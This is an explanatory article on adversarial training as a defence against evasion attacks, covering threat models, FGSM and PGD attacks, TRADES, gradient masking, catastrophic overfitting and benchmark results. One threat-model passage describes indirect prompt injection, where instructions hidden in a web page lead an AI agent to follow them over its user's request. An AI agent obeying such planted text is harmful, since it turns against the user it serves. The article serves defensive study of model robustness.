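# Adversarial training against evasion attacks, and its limits when attacks are rare

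## Evasion attacks and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attacker could use to cause errors, labelled with the correct answers. It defends against evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with innocent words to get it past a filter. Researchers have studied such attacks since the early 2000s, first on spam filters and then on neural networks. The defence needs a supply of attack examples, and its success depends heavily on where they come from.

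### Classifiers, mistakes and attackers

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the count of each keyword in a file) and returns a label. It uses adjustable parameters to compute a score from those numbers. In a two-way decision, such as malicious or harmless, the label depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. The inputs whose scores equal the threshold form the decision boundary.

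Training sets a model's parameters by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is on an example whose true label the developer knows. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can use the same calculus to hold the parameters fixed, compute how the loss changes as each *input* number changes, and change the input to raise the loss, making a mistake more likely.

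An evasion attack produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the alteration is tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that looks the same to the human eye.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attacker interferes. A poisoner controls some of the training data, labels, parameters or code before the model is finished, while an evader can change only the inputs to a finished model. NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs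 and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders test against it to see the worst case.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model resists attack is meaningless unless it specifies the attack. A threat model does this by describing what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set out these parts in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They pointed out that an input which only just crosses the decision boundary is a poor attack, since the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker tries to make the model misclassify an input with high confidence.

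Three cases show how much threat models can differ.

In the first, the attacker alters an image so that a network mislabels it. The attacker can change each pixel independently, and the only restriction is that the picture should look the same to a person.

In the second case, the attacker changes a malware file so that a detector labels it harmless. Biggio and colleagues worked with malicious PDF files, which limit the attacker's changes much more tightly. Adding an embedded object is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, and the changed file must still contain a working exploit to be of any use to the attacker.

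The third case involves an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web for its user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and when the agent reads the page, it follows them instead of the user's request. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and classifies it under attacks on generative systems, separately from evasion. It still has the same basic structure as evasion, because the model is already trained and the attacker controls only something it reads. But there is no obvious limit on what the hidden text may say.

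For images, researchers usually assume the attacker will make no change larger than a perturbation budget, written ε. They measure the size of a change with a norm, which combines the changes to all the pixels into a single number. The L-infinity norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

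The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 2.8 in the L2 norm. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both. The single-pixel change is therefore much larger in the L-infinity norm but smaller in the L2 norm. A model that withstands every attack within a budget set in one norm may fail against an attack that is modest in the other.

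With a budget in place, the attacker's task has an exact form. Given an input x with true label y and a model with parameters θ, find the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible without exceeding the budget:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Security researchers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wanted result. Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and attacked it at several L-infinity budgets. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the whole change in one step, and projected gradient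 descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and stays within the budget throughout.

| Accuracy under | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 1.7% |
| PGD | 98.6% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 32.5% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 0.15, the same network looks almost twice as robust under the weaker attack as under the stronger one. Robust accuracy measured against one attack is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack within the same budget may lower it.

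### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea of preparing a classifier for its attackers predates the current interest in neural networks. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues, traces it to work on spam in 2004 and 2005.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through and loses a little for each word added to disguise it. In their main setting, adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 when the spammer did nothing and all 481 once the spammer added the best available words. They then built a filter that computes the spammer's best move in advance. For each incoming message, it checks which spam messages a spammer would have disguised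 to look identical to it, and raises its estimate that the message is spam accordingly. That filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

This recovery is striking, but it depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds and found that it never settled. The words spammers added became common in spam and stopped disguising it, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

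Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by trial and error. Their simulated spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. Starting from one spam message and one legitimate message, the spammer swaps words until the filter's verdict changes, then searches for the disguise that needs the fewest word changes. The median disguise took 23 changes against one common type of filter and 10 against another. The spammer succeeded without knowing the filter's details but needed many test messages. The medians were 261,000 and 119,000 respectively with a 23,000-word dictionary, and 25,000 and 10,000 with a list of 1,000 common words.

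Biggio and colleagues introduced an attack that uses the gradient of the detector's score. It starts from a malicious file and repeatedly changes the file's features in the direction that most lowers the score, up to a maximum total change. On PDF malware, where each feature is the count of some keyword, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its counts. An attacker who could not see the detector did nearly as well by training an imitation of it on only 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary and the attack had too little gradient to use. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the attack could make progress again. They suggested adding the generated attacks to the training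 set as one possible remedy, but warned that better security would probably mean more false alarms.

At about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Networks still labeled about half of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but much smaller deliberate changes brought accuracy to zero. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so a black-box attacker can prepare an attack on a model of their own.

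Szegedy and colleagues then mixed adversarial examples into the training data, drawing them from a pool that they continually refreshed. A small digit-recognition network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a similar network trained with ordinary regularization. However, that gain was on unaltered digits, and appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the network's inner layers. Their procedure for finding adversarial examples was too slow for them to do much more.

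Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) removed that obstacle in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by explaining why adversarial examples occur. They argued that simple linear behaviour is enough to cause them, whereas many researchers had suspected the complicated shape of a neural network's decision boundary. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the total grows with the number of inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

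If networks behave roughly like this, one gradient calculation is enough to find a damaging change. This is FGSM:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The method took little enough compute to produce attack examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST at a budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable because each pixel is nearly all ink or all blank. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. After training on a mixture of clean digits and fresh FGSM examples, the error fell to 17.9%. Control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. Random changes gave almost no protection, so the improvement came from training on the worst changes within the budget. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it didn't show how the network would do against other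 attacks.

### Computed and collected examples

Goodfellow and colleagues could compute as many attacks on their digit classifier as they wanted, using 60,000 labelled digits, access to the model and a rule about which changes to allow. They did not need examples of real attacks. Each new version of the network gave new gradients, which they could use to compute new examples. In the strict sense, adversarial training means making new attack examples against the current model at every step.

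The defender can also collect attacks that real attackers have already made. Lowd and Meek describe an early case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper to their study of test messages. They found that adding 150 words or fewer would get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, even if the spammer never saw the filter's response. If the spammer could send test messages, 30 words were enough. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining on recent mail helped, especially when the newest messages were given extra weight. This approach is called adversarial retraining, which means adding a fixed set of attack examples to the training data and training again. It suits collected examples because a captured attack stays the same when the model changes.

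Spam is easy to collect because it arrives in bulk and its recipients can recognise it. Lowd and Meek had 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users who had volunteered. Many other attacks are rare. The base rate, meaning the share of all inputs in real use that are attacks, may be very low, and a defender may have only a few confirmed examples or none.

Whether a scarcity of real attacks matters depends on where the training examples come from. A defender who can compute every attack of concern could train just as well if nobody had ever launched one. But computing attacks requires a description of the changes an attacker can make, a practical way to search through them, and some assurance that the result is still an attack. Images meet these requirements well. As NIST notes, pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient applies directly, and slightly altering the pixels in a picture of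 a panda leaves it recognizable as a panda.

PDF malware was a fairly convenient case for Biggio and colleagues, because it is easy to raise a keyword count in a real file by adding the keyword. They cautioned that with more complex features, it can be hard to construct a real file that matches the altered numbers. For the web page with hidden instructions, there is not even a description of the possible attacks, because no budget defines the set of sentences that might redirect an agent. Edits invented by hand are a doubtful substitute. Hummel and colleagues tried misspellings, stray spaces and a polite closing phrase on a spam classifier built from a small language model. None of the spam messages they showed got through, so those edits would have given a defender no successful attacks to train on. A defender in that position has to rely much more on what real attackers have already tried,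 so it matters a great deal how many of their attempts anyone has caught.

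## How adversarial training works

A defender who can compute attacks can make searching for them part of training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a single optimisation problem, and most later methods start from that formulation.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make a model's average loss as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every input first. They then look for the parameters that keep the average loss smallest when the attacker does as much damage as the rules allow:

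min over θ of E(x, y)∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its true label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may choose from, such as every change of at most ε in the L-infinity norm. D is the distribution that inputs and labels are drawn from, and E is the average over D. Developers can't compute that average exactly, so they use the average over their training set.

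In the formula's inner maximum, the attacker finds the most damaging change to one input while θ is held fixed. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses θ so that even the most damaging changes do little harm. The attacker moves last and knows θ, so this is a white-box attacker. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

If the inner maximum is close to zero for some input, no change in S can fool the model on that input. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the changes in S and holds only if the search has found the true maximum. A practical search may stop short of it, so the loss that developers measure during training is a lower bound on the loss in the formula, and reducing the lower bound doesn't always reduce the true loss.

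### Searching for the worst change

FGSM spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative at each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε.

One step is enough if the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the edge of the budget. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, and a full-sized step can overshoot. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

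xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In this formula, xᵗ is the input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. With an L-infinity budget, projection moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

For the MNIST digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

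As the input varies, a network's loss has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearby, so it could miss a higher one. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly all the same height, so it hardly mattered which one the search found. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. They could not rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks that a gradient search would almost never reach.

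### The training loop

With a search in hand, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples, typically 128 of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run the search on each example to find a damaging change within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the attacked inputs and their original, correct labels. Move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
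4. Throw the attacked inputs away and go on to the next batch.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a run may last 100 epochs. Each time an example comes up, the training algorithm computes a new attack on it against the model's current parameters.

The third step needs justification, because changing the parameters also changes which attack is the worst. Danskin's theorem implies that if x′ is the most damaging input, a small step that lowers the loss at x′ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily throughout training.

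Developers can choose how many training examples to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and attacked inputs equally, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked inputs.

The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although the same networks performed well with ordinary training. A robust classifier has to separate boxes of half-width ε around the data points rather than just the points themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

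### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two inputs is enough to show one iteration of adversarial training. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an example with true label y (+1 or −1) is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when s has the same sign as y and a large magnitude.

Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1), with b = 0, and the training example is x = (1, 1) with label +1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model classifies the example correctly, and the loss is 0.31.

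Now suppose the attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.4. Lowering the first input lowers the score because its weight is positive, and raising the second also lowers the score because its weight is negative. The worst change moves both inputs by the full 0.4, to (0.6, 1.4). The score falls to 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, which makes the answer wrong, and the loss rises to 0.80.

The update uses this attacked input with its correct label. For a logistic classifier, a gradient step of size 0.5 adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and the same multiple to b. The multiple is 0.5 × 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which comes to 0.275 when ys = −0.2. The new weights are:

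w₁ = 2 + 0.275 × 0.6 ≈ 2.165

w₂ = −1 + 0.275 × 1.4 ≈ −0.615

The new value of b is about 0.275. A fresh search finds the same worst input, (0.6, 1.4), because neither weight has changed sign. Its score is now about +0.71, so no attack within the budget works on this example any more.

An ordinary step of the same size, taken on the clean input (1, 1), would have helped less:

| | Weights | b | Score on (1, 1) | Worst score within the budget |
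|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| After an ordinary step | (2.134, −0.866) | 0.134 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.165, −0.615) | 0.275 | 1.82 | 0.71 |

The reason lies in the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of their sizes with the signs ignored. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score of a positive example by ε × ‖w‖₁, and raises the score of a negative one by as much. A linear model therefore withstands every attack within the budget exactly when

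y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁

The left-hand side is the margin, or how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Before training, the margin was 1 and the attacker could remove 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. After the adversarial step, the margin was 1.82 and the attacker could remove only 0.4 × 2.78 = 1.11. The ordinary step also raised the margin but left the L1 norm at 3.

Making all the parameters larger does not help, because doubling w and b doubles both sides of the inequality. The model has to rely less on inputs that differ only slightly between the classes, since the attacker can cancel those differences within the budget.

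For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to show that adversarial training of a logistic classifier is the same as ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. In their experiments, an ordinary logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong under attack with a budget of 0.25.

### Fixed sets and fine-tuning

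In the example, the worst input was the same before and after the step. But if training continued on the stored point (0.6, 1.4), the second weight would turn positive at the sixth step, and the worst input would become (0.6, 0.6), which is not in the stored set. Adversarial training would find this new point on its next search, while adversarial retraining would keep using the old one because its set is fixed.

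This does little harm to a toy model with one training example. In a network with thousands of inputs, the worst change can move in far more directions, so a stored set of attacks may soon target weaknesses the network no longer has and miss new ones. But a fixed set needs no search, and it can include attacks that the defender cannot compute.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually for a short time, and it takes less compute than training from scratch. A developer can fine-tune on fresh attacks computed at every step, on a fixed collection of captured attacks, or on clean data alone. People sometimes call all three adversarial training, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing where the attacks came from and whether the developer recomputed them as the model changed.

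### TRADES

A model can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify that input correctly but have a decision boundary so close that an allowed change moves the input across it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the rates of these failures the natural error and the boundary error. Their sum is the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack within the budget can produce a wrong answer.

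The objective of Mądry and colleagues treats both kinds of failure alike. Zhang and colleagues gave each its own term, in a method they called TRADES:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and x′ is any input within the attack budget of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second term compares the outputs on the attacked and clean inputs, and is large when a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term.

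Zhang and colleagues gave a simple case in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can change every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%. Increasing 1/λ shifts training from favouring the accurate classifier to favouring the constant one.

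The trade-off is less extreme on real images, but developers still have to choose between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose about 18 points, from 26.5% to 44.7%, while clean accuracy fell about 4 points, from 91.3% to 87.0%. When they raised it further to 5, robust accuracy rose only about 6 more points, to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell about 5 more, to 81.7%.

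The training loop stays much the same, except that the search has to start a tiny random distance from x, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The second term doesn't use the true label, so developers can add unlabelled images to the training data for that term.

### Gradient masking

All these methods replace the true inner maximum with the highest loss a search finds. The training loss can then fall because the model has become harder to fool or because the search has become worse at finding changes that fool it. In the second case, called gradient masking, damaging changes still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them.

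One-step adversarial training is especially prone to gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that two very different kinds of solution bring its training loss close to zero. In one, no allowed change to an image does much damage. In the other, the loss curves so sharply around each training image that a single gradient calculation gives a useless direction for the attack.

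They found clear signs of masking in a large image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained with one-step attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One-step attacks computed on the classifier itself made it err on 26.6% of test images, while those transferred from a different, undefended network made it err on 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, since they could use the transferred images too. The gap therefore suggests that the classifier's own gradients were a poor guide for the attack. An attacker could also do better by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

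The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples showed the same sign, but more weakly. Its error rate was 17.9% on attacks computed against it and 19.6% on attacks computed against the original, undefended network.

The most direct remedy is a better search for adversarial examples, which is one reason PGD became the standard choice. Tramèr and colleagues proposed another remedy, ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacks computed on other networks. Those networks' parameters stay fixed, so training the model cannot weaken the attacks. On ImageNet, the method gave strong protection against attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Mądry and colleagues objected that an attacker with full access to such a model could still fool it reliably with PGD.

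Masking also misleads people who test defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and bypassed seven. A gradient attack may fail because the model is robust, or only because the model's gradients are useless to that attack. Comparing the result with those of transferred attacks and of searches that take more steps helps to tell which.

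### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, gradient masking can appear suddenly. After many normal epochs, accuracy against PGD can fall almost to zero within one epoch, even though the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Developers who monitor only the training loss and clean accuracy will not notice it.

The causes of catastrophic overfitting are still debated, but Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how quickly it happens. In one CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

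To find out why training didn't undo the damage, Pan measured the network along a straight line from a robust set of weights, which was a running average from earlier in training, to a collapsed set. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but 69–77% of the robust accuracy disappeared. Training follows the slope of the training loss, and there is almost no slope in this direction. Random variation between batches can therefore move the weights a long way without training correcting them. Once they have moved far enough, FGSM no longer finds damaging changes, and the network is in effect training on clean images.

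This account suggests resetting the weights to their running average, which drifts much more slowly and so can still be robust when the weights have collapsed. Pan's method checks robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights if it has dropped by more than 8 points. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of the four runs with resets did, though Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by a single epoch. By then the average was no longer robust, and the network finished with 8% robust accuracy instead of 51%. The resets also fail with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Pan's successful runs added penalties that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

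Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the attack step used in training. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that some small steps did far more damage than larger ones. As the image moves away from the original, the loss rises and then falls before the end of the full step, so an attack that always takes the full step overshoots the peak. They propose varying the step size and adjusting it to the curvature of the loss.

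Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a particular answer. They argue that FGSM's changes to images of the same class share a pattern, and that the network learns to use this pattern to identify the label. This would explain why a collapsed network can do better on FGSM images than on clean ones. To test this, they penalised shared patterns during training. At a budget of 16/255, the penalty lowered final accuracy against FGSM from 77% to 44% but raised it against ten-step PGD from 0% to 34%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also helped, but the collapse tended to come back.

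*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation, that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

These explanations could all be right, because they concern different things: the shape of the loss around an image, the clues the network uses, and the path of the weights during training. Pan's measurements come closest to explaining why the collapse persists, because they show directly how little the training loss resists it. But they come from one type of network on one dataset, and they don't fully explain what starts the drift.

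Developers should test against a stronger attack than the one used in training, and a slightly stronger one may not be enough. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network's accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke it.

### Computing cost

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass. Training with K PGD steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is about eight times as much for seven steps and eleven times for ten.

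Published figures fit this rough count. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, and Bai and colleagues give a range of 3 to 30 times. One-step training should take about twice as long as ordinary training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training took 15.4 minutes and adversarial training took 36.8 minutes, or 2.4 times as long. That would fit a very short search.

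Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 1 hour 56 minutes and plain FGSM training took 33 minutes. On a harder dataset with larger images, PGD took about 8 hours and FGSM about 2 hours 15 minutes.

One way to make adversarial training faster is to compute the gradients for the weights and the input in the same backward pass, which adds little computation. Free adversarial training uses these gradients to update the weights and the attack together. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can grow stronger, and runs fewer epochs to make up for the repeats. Wong, Rice and Kolter noted in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it still needed more than 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, when ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively.

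Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM and started each attack from a random point within the budget. According to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), this simple change gave results comparable to PGD training. It made one-step training practical but doesn't reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and colleagues did three runs with random starts at the larger budget of 16/255, and all three collapsed.

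Other methods save work on the search or try to make one step go further:

- Curriculum methods begin with a short search and lengthen it as the network improves.
- Some one-step methods start each attack from the changes found in earlier epochs. This can take a lot of memory. In Pan and Yao's test on the harder dataset, one such method used 18.6 gigabytes, against 4.6 for plain FGSM training.
- Others add a penalty that keeps the loss from curving sharply around the training images, so that a single step remains a good search. The penalty has its own cost. One well-known version took 10 hours on the harder dataset, longer than PGD training itself.

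The best of these methods now come close to multi-step training in robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 comparison, one came within half a percentage point of the best multi-step method and took 37% as long to train. Others were much less dependable. One averaged 32% robust accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A developer who has to repeat failed runs loses some of the time saved.

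All these figures are based on the assumption that each step of an attack requires one gradient calculation. If the attack has to be a working file, someone also has to build and test that file, which can take far longer than the calculation.

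## How much robustness it gains, and what it costs

On image benchmarks, where generating attack examples takes only computing time, adversarial training makes models much more robust. It also lowers their accuracy on ordinary images and requires many more of those images for training.

### AutoAttack and the measured gains

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 8/255 labelled about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step PGD attack used in training and to 45.8% under a 20-step version.

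Such gaps made results from different teams hard to compare, because each team chose its own attack and settings. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four attacks:

- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident.
- The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
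- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help.

An image counts as robust only if the network withstands all four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each search has finished, and the variety of its attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that gradient masking is unlikely to inflate the scores, because Square Attack needs no gradients.

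AutoAttack is also a somewhat stronger attack than a long PGD search. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), four robust ImageNet networks scored 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. To keep the test reliable, its maintainers generally accept only defences that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation while classifying, according to a copy of their documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and sometimes fool it on more inputs than AutoAttack does. MeanSparse, a method that damps small variations inside an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered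 its score to 73.10%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. However, the paper also tested networks with its own mix of FGSM and PGD, and reached the same conclusions with both methods for nearly every type of network.

The best CIFAR-10 result on the leaderboard is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The ImageNet figures below are for the leaderboard's top entry as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All budgets are in the L-infinity norm.

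| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Top entry | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Top entry (MeanSparse) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, since adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Reznik and colleagues list a network of the same design without MeanSparse that did about as well, with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. Outside the leaderboard, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the same perturbation budget with a much larger network.

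Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, one of the easiest photographic datasets in use, has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. The best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for the networks on the leaderboard. Where an exact match for the architecture existed, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With a weaker threat on CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5, the drop was 4.0 points. These estimates are rough because the figures for ordinary training come from published sources with differing training recipes.

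The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On clean images, the best robust CIFAR-10 network in the table is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary one, but the comparison favors the robust network because it is larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images.

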